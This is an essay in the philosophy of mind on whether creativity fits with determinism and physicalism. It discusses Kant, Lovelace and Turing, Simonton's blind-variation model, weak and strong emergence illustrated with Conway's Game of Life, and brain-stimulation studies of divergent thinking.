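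Many causes may have contributed to such a dream. Kekulé knew a lot of chemistry, badly wanted to find benzene's structure, and had seen atoms in this way before. He had studied architecture, which may have trained his visual imagination, and perhaps he had recently visited a zoo or watched dancers join hands in a circle. The zoo and the dancers had nothing to do with benzene, so they could not have given him a structure to copy or a method for finding one. His knowledge of chemistry made success more likely but was not enough by itself. The missing idea came from nothing only in the sense that it came from outside the problem.

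Kronfeldner calls such influences coincidental. A trip to the zoo has causes, and so does an interest in benzene, but neither set of causes explains why the two came together in one man's dream. Coincidences like this can surprise everyone involved even if determinism is true.

Kekulé's dream may never have happened. John Wotiz and Susanna Rudofsky challenged his report of it in the 1980s, and Kronfeldner agrees that psychologists should not use it as evidence about insight and treats it as a hypothetical case. Wotiz also suspected that Kekulé owed the idea of the benzene ring to earlier chemists such as Auguste Laurent, who had published a hexagonal formula in 1854, though other historians defend Kekulé. This dispute supports Kronfeldner's account because it is about whether Kekulé copied, and neither side thinks his credit depends on whether his brain obeyed causal laws.

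Whatever happened in Kekulé's case, sudden insight after a rest is common enough to study. Stokes and Paul describe experiments in which Steven Smith and Steven Blankenship gave people puzzles and misled some of them into a wrong approach. Those who took a break did better when they returned than those who kept trying, presumably because they had forgotten the wrong approach. Dustin Stokes suggests that the brain may also stay active on the problem during the break. Work on a problem strengthens connections between nerve cells, and activity in these networks can continue after attention has moved elsewhere, so the solution may seem to come from nowhere. Nobody has yet traced a particular insight to such activity, and the proposal is only a sketch of a possible explanation.

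### Kant, Lovelace and Turing on rules

If creativity excludes routine, it may seem to exclude machines, which only follow rules. Kant drew a similar contrast in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), where he defined genius as the talent that "gives the rule to art". On his account, a genius follows no rule for making the work and cannot explain afterwards how he made it. Other artists then study the finished work and extract rules from it. Kant denied that Newton was a genius, because he thought Newton could show others every step that led to his discoveries. This seems unfair to Newton, because a scientist's proof shows why her result is correct but may reveal very little about how she thought of it.

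The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that explaining how something happens is different from giving instructions for doing it. Biologists can explain how a bat finds its way by echoes without being able to do it themselves. Physiologists can explain digestion, even though most people can't say how they digest their food. So science may be able to explain genius, though people often take Kant to imply that it never could.

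Turing (1950) made a closely related distinction in his paper on whether machines can think. A *rule of conduct* is an instruction that a person can know and act on, such as stopping at red lights. A *law of behaviour* is a law of nature as it applies to a person's body. Turing's example is "if you pinch him he will squeak". Kant may be right that a genius has no rule of conduct for producing masterpieces, but that is no reason to think laws of behaviour do not apply to him.

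The best-known claim that machines cannot originate ideas is Ada Lovelace's. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything.

Turing answered two versions of Lovelace's objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the effect of applying familiar principles. If being taught rules out originality in machines, it rules it out in people too. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought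 his opponents were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

The University of Birmingham's 2021 article *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* calls it "peculiar" to turn a point about originating into one about surprise. That seems right, because surprise depends on the observer, and a pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic. Lovelace had even allowed that the engine might give us numerical results we would not otherwise have thought to obtain.

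Turing's remark about consequences is a better answer to Lovelace. A person who gives an instruction does not automatically know everything that follows from it. The basic principles of arithmetic imply that there are infinitely many primes, but people counted for thousands of years before anyone proved it. Likewise, the people who prompted OpenAI's model in 2026 did not know the new proofs it would return, so they cannot have ordered it to take those particular steps.

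Turing also proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. The machine's behavior would depend on its experience as well as its original program, and its teacher might know little about what was going on inside it. We do not usually say that a child's ideas belong to the teacher, though a defender of Lovelace could say this about the machine's ideas.

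Fernandez (2025), in *Emerging Ideas*, combines Kant with Kronfeldner and takes creativity to require independence from a rule. This raises the harder puzzle of how an algorithm, which consists only of precise rules, could produce something creative. Part of the answer is that more than one set of rules is involved. Every step of a proof obeys the rules of logic, but these rules also permit countless useless steps and don't determine which one to take next. Similarly, a program that composes music obeys its code at every step, but the code need not contain a rule for writing the melody it produces, or even for writing in that style. Fernandez goes further and proposes that creative results are emergent relative to the rules that produce them.

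This doesn't make every program creative. The formula for solving quadratic equations leads straight to the answer, and we know it will work, so a program that applies it is as routine as the potter making his hundredth pot. Programs are more promising when they search for an answer whose location isn't known in advance.

### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all creative thought is a search of this sort. He called it *blind variation and selective retention*. It has four steps:

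1. A person meets a problem that her existing knowledge does not solve.
2. She produces candidate solutions without knowing which of them will work.
3. She tests them, either in her head or in the world.
4. She keeps what works and drops the rest, and may start again from what she kept.

Campbell thought that the second step had to be blind whenever someone learns something new, because she cannot use knowledge she does not yet have. Plato had raised a similar puzzle in the *Meno* about how we can look for something if we do not know what it is. Campbell's steps suggest that we can do so because we can know what would count as a solution, and so recognise one when we find it, without knowing beforehand which candidate it will be.

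A blind search need not be random. Campbell's example was a radar beam, which sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern whether or not there is an aircraft in any given direction. Simonton's *Creative Thoughts as Acts of Free Will* (2013) adds the computer program BACON, which rediscovered Kepler's third law, the relation between a planet's distance from the sun and the time it takes to orbit. This was not a new discovery, since people had chosen the problem and knew the answer. But BACON tried formulas in order, starting with the simplest, with no information about how complicated the right one would be.

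Simonton makes the theory more precise by giving each candidate three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the probability that the person will think of it at the start.
- *u* is its usefulness, or the probability that it will work.
- *v* is how far she already knows whether it will work.

He then defines

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*

A candidate idea is creative to the extent that it works, was unlikely to come to mind, and was not already known to work. It is *sighted*, the opposite of blind, to the extent that it works, came to mind readily, and was already known to work.

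In a classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, two cords hang from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. The task is to tie their ends together, and the room contains a few objects, including a pole and a pair of pliers. The table shows four things someone might try, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Candidate | *p* | *u* | *v* | Creativity | Sightedness |
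|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one cord and walk to the other | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the second cord over with the pole | 0.30 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Use the pliers as tongs to grab the second cord | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie the pliers to one cord and swing it | 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.855 | 0.005 |

For the last candidate, the creativity score is 0.95 × 1 × 0.90 = 0.855. The weight turns the cord into a pendulum, so the person can hold the other cord and catch the first as it swings towards her. Before she tries anything, the two ideas with the pliers look equally promising, since they have the same *p* and *v*. The theory needs selection as well as variation because she can only find out by testing that the tongs are too short and the pendulum works.

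One of Simonton's examples shows a weakness in the formula. A student with no idea what to study reads through an alphabetical list of 100 university subjects and finds one that suits her perfectly. If *p* is 0.01, *u* is 1 and *v* is 0, her choice scores 0.99 for creativity. But she has only picked an item from a list that somebody else drew up. Simonton calls the factor (1 − *p*) originality, but it measures how unlikely she was to think of the subject, while originality in Kronfeldner's sense depends on where she got the idea.

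### Does blind variation explain creativity?

Kronfeldner objects that the theory describes creativity without explaining it. Her argument depends on what "blind" means.

Mutations are *undirected*, in that tall trees do not make giraffes more likely to have mutations for longer necks. If "blind" means undirected, the theory is wrong about most human thinking, because what we know about a problem affects which ideas occur to us. For example, hardly anyone in Maier's experiment would have tried singing to the cords, because people know that singing doesn't move cords.

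If "blind" means only that nothing guarantees success, the theory is true, since people have plenty of bad ideas. But it then adds nothing to the claim that creative people go beyond what they know and cannot foresee the result. Kronfeldner compares the theory to the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

In his earlier work Simonton gave the theory more content by proposing an unconscious process that combines ideas more or less by chance. This would be a real explanation if the process existed, but it is very hard to observe, and Kronfeldner thinks the indirect evidence is against it. She finds ordinary processes that we know exist, such as memory, analogy and mental imagery, more promising. Stokes and Paul also favor the simpler explanation, and doubt that humans would have evolved a mechanism just for creativity.

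Defenders have conceded some points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simonton now considers the comparison with Darwinian evolution misleading. He also stresses that blindness comes in degrees, so knowledge makes some ideas more sighted than others without refuting the theory. He denies that the theory is empty. He says computer models that treat ideas as combinations have reproduced important features of creativity, and he links blind variation to traits psychologists can measure, such as openness to experience and a wide range of associations.

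The models and the traits are the best part of this defence, because they could turn out to be wrong. The formulas help less. In a computer simulation, Simonton found that the most creative candidates were all low in sightedness, although most candidates low in sightedness were not very creative. But he had drawn *p*, *u* and *v* at random, and the result follows from how he defined creativity and sightedness, so it is no evidence about people.

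Kronfeldner therefore seems right that the general theory does not explain how anyone came to think of a pendulum or a benzene ring. The theory is still a good answer to Hausman, who claimed that causes could not lead to anything genuinely new. A process of trial and selection can have a cause at every step and still reach a result that nobody knew beforehand, and we can show this without knowing how the candidates arise.

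### Would randomness help?

Someone who dislikes determinism may hope that chance leaves room for creativity. Bob Doyle, who runs the website Information Philosopher, calls creativity and free will "two sides of the same coin". On his account, chance first supplies possibilities, and a person's character and desires then determine which one she chooses.

Some physical events may well be truly random. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, even Laplace's demon could not predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. If an event like this helped to set off McCartney's dream, the demon could not have predicted "Yesterday" either. But nobody thinks that a decaying atom is creative, so being unpredictable is not enough to make something creative.

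Creativity does not seem to need true randomness. Imagine two copies of a program that composes by trying out variations on a theme. One takes its random numbers from radioactive decay, and the other uses a *pseudorandom* generator, a fixed calculation whose results only look random. Suppose that by luck both receive the same numbers and write the same excellent tune. Neither has copied more or relied more on routine than the other, so it would be odd to call only the first one creative. Chance can help by leading a search away from familiar ideas, but a pseudorandom generator can do that just as well.

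Hausman might say that he wanted something more than chance. He thought that genuine novelty was disconnected from the past, and a random event still partly depends on the past, since earlier conditions fix how probable it is. But if a melody had no connection with anything before it, it would have no connection with the composer's skill, taste or years of practice, and it would be hard to see why the composer deserved any credit for it.

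Chance would not support dualism either, because a physicalist can accept that some physical events, such as the decay of an atom, happen at random.

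## What it means for creativity to be emergent

Many people would say that "Yesterday" *emerged* from events in McCartney's brain. The word is attractive because it leaves out the soul without seeming to reduce the song to brain cells firing. But people use it for very different claims, some of which are incompatible with physicalism.

### Two definitions of weak emergence

In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) distinguishes two senses of "emergent". A high-level phenomenon is *strongly* emergent if the truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. It is *weakly* emergent if those truths are "unexpected given the principles governing the low-level domain".

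In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of many small parts whose states change according to a rule. Bedau calls a large-scale state of the system weakly emergent if and only if we can derive it from the rule and the system's external conditions, "but only by simulation". The external conditions are the starting state, anything that later enters from outside, and the outcome of any chance event. Simulating the system means applying the rule repeatedly and working out every state along the way. This definition does not refer to what anyone expects.

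Both philosophers illustrate their definitions with the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is alive or dead, and the next state of a cell depends on its eight neighbours:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive. Any other live cell dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. Any other dead cell stays dead.

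A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells. Here are its first four steps, with O for a live cell:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. O . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . O .    O . O .    . . O .    . O . .    . . O .
O O O .    . O O .    O . O .    . . O O    . . . O
. . . .    . O . .    . O O .    . O O .    . O O O
```

At every step two cells die and two come alive. The table gives each cell by row and column, counting from the top left.

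| Step | Cells that die | Cells that come alive (three live neighbours each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2) and (3,1), with one live neighbour each | (2,1) and (4,2) |
| 2 | (2,1), with one live neighbour, and (3,2), with four | (3,1) and (4,3) |
| 3 | (2,3) and (3,1), with one live neighbour each | (2,2) and (3,4) |
| 4 | (2,2), with one live neighbour, and (3,3), with four | (2,3) and (4,4) |

After four steps the original shape reappears, one cell lower and one cell further right. The pattern will keep travelling diagonally until something gets in its way, although no cell moves and the rule contains nothing about movement.

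The two definitions classify the glider differently. Few people who read the rule would expect a travelling pattern, so for Chalmers the glider is a standard example of weak emergence. For Bedau, a lone glider's future is not weakly emergent, because after seeing four steps we can calculate the rest, such as that after 4,000 steps it will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right.

Bedau's own example is the R pentomino, another pattern of five live cells. It grows irregularly, scattering debris and throwing off gliders, and settles down after 1,103 steps, though someone who watched only the first few hundred might think it would grow for ever. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out that it settles is to run the game. Even Laplace's demon would have to go through the steps, though it could do so much faster than we can.

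Bedau admits that he cannot prove this. Conway showed that patterns in the game can work together as a universal computer of the kind Turing described, so no single procedure can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But there might still be a short cut for the R pentomino.

The philosopher Paul Hovda treats emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs. Deriving that a glider travels forever takes four steps of simulation and a little reasoning, while deriving the fate of the R pentomino seems to take 1,103 steps. This is better than drawing a sharp line, since we had to simulate something to learn how even a glider moves. The exact amount of simulation needed may depend on which methods of proof we allow.

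In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain objects that Bedau's definition is too broad. Many states of the game are patternless scatters of live and dead cells, and often we can derive these only by simulation too. Berenstain therefore adds that a weakly emergent state must be *algorithmically compressible*, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of all its cells. We can describe a chessboard much more briefly than by listing the colours of its 64 squares, but a truly random scatter has no description shorter than the full list.

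This condition excludes less than it seems to. "The R pentomino after 1,000 steps" is a short description of an untidy pattern, and anyone who knows the rule could reconstruct the pattern from it. The same is true of any untidy pattern that grows from a simple start. To exclude these patterns too, we would have to require that a pattern help us predict something we have not yet observed. Berenstain borrows such a requirement from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross.

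| Fact about the Game of Life | Chalmers | Bedau | Berenstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone glider travels for ever | Weakly emergent, if unexpected | Not emergent | Not emergent |
| The R pentomino settles down | Weakly emergent, if unexpected | Weakly emergent, unless there is a short cut | Weakly emergent, unless there is a short cut |
| A random start leads to a random scatter | Probably not emergent, since nobody is surprised | Weakly emergent, unless there is a short cut | Not emergent |

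### In the world or only in our knowledge?

Chalmers's weak emergence depends on an observer. In a 1990 note attached to the later paper, he called emergence "a psychological property". The physicist Sean Carroll, who discussed emergence on his podcast in 2024, complains about definitions that rely on words like "novelty" and "surprise", because what surprises one person may not surprise another.

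Bedau means his definition to depend on whether a short cut exists, not on whether anyone has found it. If a mathematician discovered one for the R pentomino, we would learn that its fate had never been weakly emergent. The philosopher Jessica Wilson objects that this is still only a matter of knowledge, since the large-scale pattern is nothing over and above the cells. Berenstain replies by comparing weak emergence to the irrationality of a number. Nobody can write an irrational number as a ratio of two whole numbers, but the reason is a property of the number rather than a limit on our abilities.

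Both seem partly right. Whether a short cut exists is an objective fact, but it is about how one description follows from another and adds nothing to the grid.

In a later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau describes two ways six evenly spaced gliders might appear. An irregular mess might happen to produce them, in which case we can only recount the history of each cell. Or they might come from a *glider gun*, a pattern that sends out gliders at regular intervals. Then we can say something more general, because any gun of that type would have produced the same stream, even with its cells arranged differently. Similarly, if a transit strike puts too many cars on the road and causes traffic jams, people will be late for work whichever cars are in front of them.

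Talent may be more like the gun, and a particular melody more like the accidental stream. McCartney wrote good tunes throughout the 1960s, so his training and taste would probably have led him to some good tune in those months even if his brain cells had fired differently on the night of the dream. But he may have come up with this particular tune because of details of that night that no general account of musical talent would include.

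### Strong emergence and its critics

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad was the best-known early defender of strong emergence. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) described an ideal he called Pure Mechanism, which allows only one kind of stuff, one kind of change (change of position), one law by which particles affect each other in pairs, and one simple way of adding up the effects. He argued that this could not be the whole truth about the world, even if it correctly described how particles affect each other. Things look red and feel hot, or at least seem to, so he concluded that there must also be laws connecting arrangements of particles with colour and warmth. He thought nobody could reduce these laws to laws of motion.

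Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors* recounts Broad's most famous illustration of emergence. An archangel with unlimited mathematical powers and the ability to perceive the microscopic world could deduce the structure of ammonia but not its smell.

In *The Mind and its Place in Nature*, Broad (1925) argued that chemistry offered plausible cases of emergence too, because nobody could deduce a compound's behaviour from the behaviour of its separate elements. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bond. So a failure to deduce something may reflect only the science of the day. Broad wanted scientists to admit it if there were "new types of law at certain levels", but he thought it worth looking for a mechanistic explanation first, since we learn a lot about the details even if we fail. Chalmers now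 recognises only one clear case of strong emergence, which is consciousness.

Defenders of strong emergence often add that emergent properties have effects of their own on the parts they emerge from, which philosophers call *downward causation*. Jaegwon Kim's *exclusion argument* is directed against this. Applied to McCartney's idea for the tune, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If the idea was strongly emergent, it was something over and above the physical events in his brain.
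2. Physical events in his brain and body were enough to make his fingers move to the right keys.
3. The movement did not have two separate causes, each of which was enough by itself.
4. So if the idea was strongly emergent, it did not make his fingers move.

The third premise has exceptions, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment. But it would be strange if every deliberate movement were a coincidence of this sort. A defender of strong emergence could instead reject the second premise and say that the ordinary laws of physics do not fully determine what happens in a brain. This position is coherent, but it predicts that brain cells sometimes behave in ways those laws cannot explain, and nobody has observed this. The remaining option is to accept the conclusion, which makes the emergent idea an epiphenomenon.

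The argument does not threaten weak emergence. A wave that knocks down a sandcastle moves each grain of sand, but it does not compete with its own water molecules as a cause, because it consists of them. Bedau says a weakly emergent cause is likewise just many small causes added together.

Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", because strongly emergent properties by definition have causal powers that do not come from the powers of the parts. That alone does not rule it out, since Newton's attraction across empty space also seemed magical at first, but it explained the orbits of the planets. Strong emergence has had no comparable success. When Bedau looked for scientific uses of it, he found that philosophers kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were by then about 25 years old.

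### Is strong emergence dualism under another name?

Chalmers thinks that an exact copy of your brain would have the same experiences as you, but only because of special laws that connect brains with experience. If those laws were different, the same brain might have no experience at all. So on his view, consciousness supervenes on the physical facts in any world with our laws, but not in every possible world. This is property dualism, even if we also call consciousness emergent.

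William Hasker goes further and calls his view *emergent dualism*. He holds that the mind is an immaterial substance that a living brain generates and that can act on the brain in return. Unlike Descartes, Hasker thinks minds develop naturally, as organisms do, but his view is still a form of substance dualism. He even thinks a mind could survive death if God gave it a new body.

Hasker compares the mind to a magnetic field, which differs from the magnet that generates it. The comparison doesn't help him much, because a magnetic field is physical, and physicists can calculate it from the charges and spins of the particles in the magnet. Hasker needs an example of a physical thing producing a non-physical one.

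One version of strong emergence is not dualist. Chalmers describes a possible world in which all the basic properties are physical, but special laws apply to certain large arrangements of matter. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, our own world is like this, because particles follow a different law when a measurement takes place. A brain subject to such a law would contain nothing non-physical, but a physicist who had studied only small systems would make wrong predictions about it.

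None of this gives us a reason to think that the melody of "Yesterday" was strongly emergent. McCartney played it on a piano, so anyone who knew all the physical facts about that morning could deduce the notes. A special law for large arrangements of matter might have made the notes impossible to predict from the ordinary laws and the state of his brain the night before, but we have no evidence of such a law. If Chalmers is right, what the tune sounded like to McCartney may have been strongly emergent, but the same would be true of experiences that involve no creativity, such as smelling his breakfast.

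### Emergence from a rule

Weak emergence looks more promising as an account of creativity. Fernandez relies on something like it when he proposes that creative results emerge from rules. An emergent pattern depends on its base but is distinct from it. Gliders, for example, would not exist without the rule of the Game of Life, but the rule contains no description of them. Fernandez calls this *algorithmic emergence* and suggests that creativity requires it, in addition to novelty and usefulness.

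The main example is CreaCogs, Ana-Maria Olteteanu's computer model of insight. In one puzzle based on it, a child's teddy bear has blown over a fence that you cannot climb, and there is a clothesline with a hook in your yard. The model stores objects with their usual uses, so at first it treats the clothesline as something for drying clothes. When none of its stored plans works, it searches its knowledge, separates the hook from the rest of the clothesline, and reuses the parts as a fishing rod. Fernandez argues that the new plan emerges from the search, because it depends on the search but appears all at once and is not a step in it.

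Weak emergence in Bedau's sense may be a feature of creative processes, but it is too common to distinguish them from other processes. Bedau calls it the rule rather than the exception, and thinks that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify. Requiring novelty and usefulness as well does not exclude enough cases. Suppose that a flood cuts a new channel, which happens to water a dry valley. The channel is new and useful, and perhaps nobody could have derived its course except by simulating the flood, but the river was not creative.

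Fernandez also offers an explanation for why creative programs so often seem like borderline cases. The programmer has to spell out a procedure that produces the creative results. Once we know the procedure, the results no longer surprise us, so they seem less creative, even though they are just as emergent as before. Programmers who present their work as creative AI are therefore "trying to do the same insight problem twice".

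This treats two different situations as one. If you have already solved the teddy bear puzzle, you cannot have the same insight again, so your second solution is routine rather than spontaneous. But if you only learn how somebody else solved it, your knowledge does not make their solution any less creative. Fernandez may well be right about why we hesitate to call programs creative, but if so, the hesitation reflects something about us and is not evidence that the programs lack creativity.

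Knowing a procedure does not always remove the surprise, as the R pentomino shows. Fernandez's effect should be strongest for small programs like CreaCogs, because a person can follow their searches.

### The self-organising mind

Psychologists have also tried to explain creativity through emergence. Gabora (2016), in *Honing Theory*, describes the mind as a *self-organising* system, in which order arises from interactions among the parts without a plan or outside controller. The parts are a person's beliefs, attitudes, memories and habits, which together make up a *worldview*.

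Creative work begins when something does not fit this worldview, such as an unsolved problem or a story that does not make sense. The mismatch raises what Gabora calls *psychological entropy*, which is uncertainty that arouses anxiety or curiosity. We then look at the problem in a new context, which changes how we understand it and suggests another context. This repeats until the arousal fades, and our wider worldview may change in the process.

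Gabora thinks a half-formed idea can be a single thing that could develop in several ways, depending partly on the context in which we consider it. This differs from Campbell's blind variation and selective retention because it does not require a creative person to produce many separate candidates and choose among them.

Gabora explains how people connect distant ideas by looking at how the brain stores memories. Each memory involves many nerve cells. Each cell responds most strongly to one feature and more weakly to similar features, so memories that share features also share cells, and one memory can bring back another even if the person has never connected them. Broad attention brings in cells that respond to less relevant features, which can lead the person to more distant ideas, while narrow attention lets the person work out the details. If Kekulé did dream of snakes, this might be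 how he got from a chain of atoms to a snake, since both are long and flexible.

This part of the theory proposes a mechanism and could turn out to be false. The part about entropy is harder to test. In physics and information theory, we calculate entropy from the probabilities of a system's possible states, but nobody has a list of the possible states of a worldview, so we have to rely on signs such as arousal. If we also inferred that someone's entropy was high from the fact that they kept working on a problem, and low from the fact that they stopped, we could not then use entropy to explain why they kept working or stopped.

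### When two concepts make a third

Gabora also points to experiments on combined concepts. People do not consider talking typical of pets or of birds, but they do consider it typical of pet birds. Psychologists call such a property an *emergent attribute*. In 2002, Zachary Estes and Thomas Ward studied how new attributes emerge when people modify a concept. Earlier researchers had tried to find out how often this happens.

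*Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) reviews several of these experiments. In one, some people listed attributes of two categories and of their overlap, and others rated how important each attribute was to each of the three. An attribute counted as emergent if people rated it unimportant for both categories but important for the overlap. Only 3 of 174 attributes met this standard for both wordings of the combination, "birds which are pets" and "pets which are birds", and 11 met it for at least one. Sarah Hampson's study of pairs of personality traits found no emergent attributes.

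Combinations of social categories gave more striking results. Reid Hastie and colleagues had people rate, for example, feminists, bank tellers and feminist bank tellers on scales such as warm to cold. Ratings of the combination fell outside the range of the ratings of its parts 33% of the time for pairs that seemed to clash, and 23% of the time for pairs that seemed to go together. These percentages are not comparable with Hampton's 3 out of 174, because a rating can fall outside the range without the person thinking of any new attribute. But people often invent an explanation when they have to make sense of an odd combination. In another study, people asked to describe a Harvard-educated carpenter suggested that the carpenter had become disillusioned with business.

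Hampton thinks that emergent attributes come from two sources. Sometimes people remember examples, as when people who know about parrots say that pet birds talk. At other times they imagine a situation and solve a problem in it. Someone who imagines keeping a skunk as a pet will soon realise that it would stink up the house, and may suggest surgery to prevent this. Only the second process involves creative thinking, and only a little. Most of the emergent attributes in Hampton's study seemed to come from memory.

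When someone calls an attribute emergent, we should ask what it emerged from. Talking, as an attribute of pet birds, is emergent relative to the concepts of a pet and a bird, but not relative to everything people know, since anyone who knows about parrots can easily work out that some pet birds talk.

### Does "emergent" explain anything?

A critic may say that the word "emergent" only names a gap in our knowledge. On this view, saying that "Yesterday" emerged from the activity of McCartney's brain means that his brain produced it and we don't know how. Carroll offers a useful test, which is to ask anyone who calls something emergent whether the laws of the lower level still hold without change. Both answers are worth discussing, but someone who calls creativity emergent without giving either has not told us whether they accept physicalism.

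A defender can reply that "emergent" has a definite meaning in Bedau's sense. If a melody is weakly emergent, no simple formula will let us derive it from the state of the composer's brain, and we would have to follow the process step by step. This is a substantial claim and might be false, but it is about what kind of explanation to expect, and we still need the explanation. For example, if you know only that gliders emerge from the rule of the Game of Life, you can't say how fast they move or in which direction.

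We explained the glider by identifying its parts, the cells, stating exactly how they interact, and deriving its movement step by step. We can also test the explanation by intervening. If we kill the glider's top cell at the start, the rule implies that within three steps the other four will turn into a ring of six live cells that never changes. Anyone can check this on squared paper.

An explanation of a creative idea must likewise say what the relevant parts are and how they affect one another, and then either derive the idea or correctly predict what happens when we change something. Hampton's account of pet birds could pass this test. If "talks" comes from remembering parrots, people who have never heard of a talking bird should not list it. They might still say that pet birds live in cages, because they can work out that a pet bird would otherwise fly away.

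Researchers can derive the new images that certain image generators produce, but nobody can derive a melody from the about 86 billion nerve cells in a human brain. For now, explanations of human creativity have to rely mainly on intervention, which means changing the activity of part of the brain and seeing what happens to people's ideas.

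## What the brain evidence shows

To find out how changes in the brain affect people's ideas, researchers need a test that takes a few minutes, so that they can use it while a surgeon stimulates part of a patient's brain. Many use the *alternate uses task*, in which a person sees an ordinary object, such as a shoe, and has about a minute to think of other things to do with it. Psychologists call this *divergent thinking* because the problem has many acceptable answers.

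### Scoring the answers

*Fluency* is the number of valid uses a person thinks of, and *originality* is how unusual those uses are. One way to measure originality is to see how many other people gave the same answer. Shofty, Gonen and colleagues (2022), in *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking*, compared each answer with those of 92 healthy adults. An answer scored 0 if more than 5% of the adults had given it, 1 if 2% to 5% had, and 2 if fewer than 2% had. Here are three uses for a shoe:

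| Use | Share of the 92 adults | Originality |
|---|---|---|
| Door stop | 14.1% | 0 |
| Banging it to make a noise | 2.1% | 1 |
| Putting it on your head to practise balancing | 1.08% | 2 |

Someone who gave all three answers would have a fluency of 3 and an average originality of 1, while someone who gave only the last would have a fluency of 1 and an originality of 2. The scale is coarse, since 2.1% of 92 people is two people and 1.08% is one.

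The other common measure is *semantic distance*. A program turns each word or phrase into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the contexts in which the word appears in a large body of text. Words with similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between the vector for the object and the vector for the answer, then

semantic distance = 1 − cos θ

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. These scores agree quite well with people's ratings of originality. But an answer unrelated to the object also gets a high score, so the distance reflects novelty but doesn't measure usefulness.

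According to *Creativity at rest*, people's scores on the task of thinking of uses for a shoe predict how many creative achievements they report and how highly experts rate their creative work. This is some evidence that the task is relevant to art and science, though doubt is still reasonable and psychologists dispute how good a measure it is.

### Two brain networks

In this research, a brain network is a set of areas whose activity tends to rise and fall together, even if they are far apart. Two networks matter most here. The *default mode network* is active when we remember our past, imagine a situation or let our minds wander, and it usually becomes less active when we attend to the world. The *executive control network* helps us hold information in mind, keep to a goal and evaluate ideas. A popular theory is that the default mode network produces ideas and the executive control network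 directs and checks them.

Brain scans give this theory some support. Beaty, Benedek and colleagues (2015), in *Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production*, found that core areas of the two networks became more closely linked as people worked on a divergent thinking task. *Dynamic switching between brain networks predicts creative ability* (2025) combined ten samples totaling 2,433 people from five countries. The researchers scanned people at rest and measured how their brains switched between the two networks. This switching predicted divergent thinking but not general intelligence.

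These are correlations, though, and something else might explain them. For example, people who daydream a lot might both switch more and score higher. Interventions provide better evidence of causes.

### Changing the brain to change ideas

Shofty and colleagues worked with patients who were awake during surgery for brain tumours. Surgeons often keep such patients awake to find the areas needed for speech and avoid cutting them. They stimulate the exposed surface of the brain with a weak current, which briefly disrupts a small patch of tissue. The team scanned each patient before surgery to map the default mode network. Thirteen patients completed the study, nine with a planned stimulation site inside the network and four with a site outside it. Each did the alternate uses task for five objects without stimulation and then for five others with it.

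Fluency fell during stimulation and originality did not change. But fluency fell about as much in the four control patients as in the other nine, so the planned comparison gave no evidence that the default mode network was responsible. Every patient had the shoe and the paper clip first and the car tyre and the pencil later, so fluency might have fallen because the second pair was harder.

The researchers suspected that the brain had shifted during surgery, causing the current to miss some of its targets. They regrouped the patients by how closely the connections of each recorded stimulation site resembled the default mode network. Fluency now fell clearly in patients whose sites had connections closely resembling the network's, but not in the others. Both groups had the same objects, so the objects cannot explain the difference. Still, the researchers chose this grouping after the planned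 one had failed, which makes a chance result more likely.

*Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking* (Bartoli, Devara and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 13 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Activity in the two networks was similar while the patients looked at an object and thought about its uses, then diverged when they began to answer.

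Nine of the patients also received stimulation in the default mode network, mostly near the front of the brain. They did the task in three blocks, with the current on only in the second. Median semantic distance was 0.97 without stimulation and 0.94 with it. The distance fell when the current came on and recovered afterwards, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation. The patients also did a mind-wandering task, in which they watched a coloured shape for 20 seconds and then reported their thoughts. Stimulation had no measurable effect on these reports.

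Originality fell very little. The typical angle between object and answer in the formula went from about 88 degrees to about 87. Bartoli and colleagues report that fluency did not change, but this is hard to establish with nine patients. Their measure of the number and variety of answers fell by 9%, from 5.04 to 4.59, and the results varied too much to rule out chance. The study also had no comparison site outside the network.

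One study found a loss of fluency without a loss of originality, and the other found the reverse. The teams stimulated different parts of the brain and scored the answers differently, and either difference could explain the conflict. Both teams suggest that the current may have interfered with memory. If you cannot recall much about shoes, you may think of fewer uses for them or fall back on the obvious ones.

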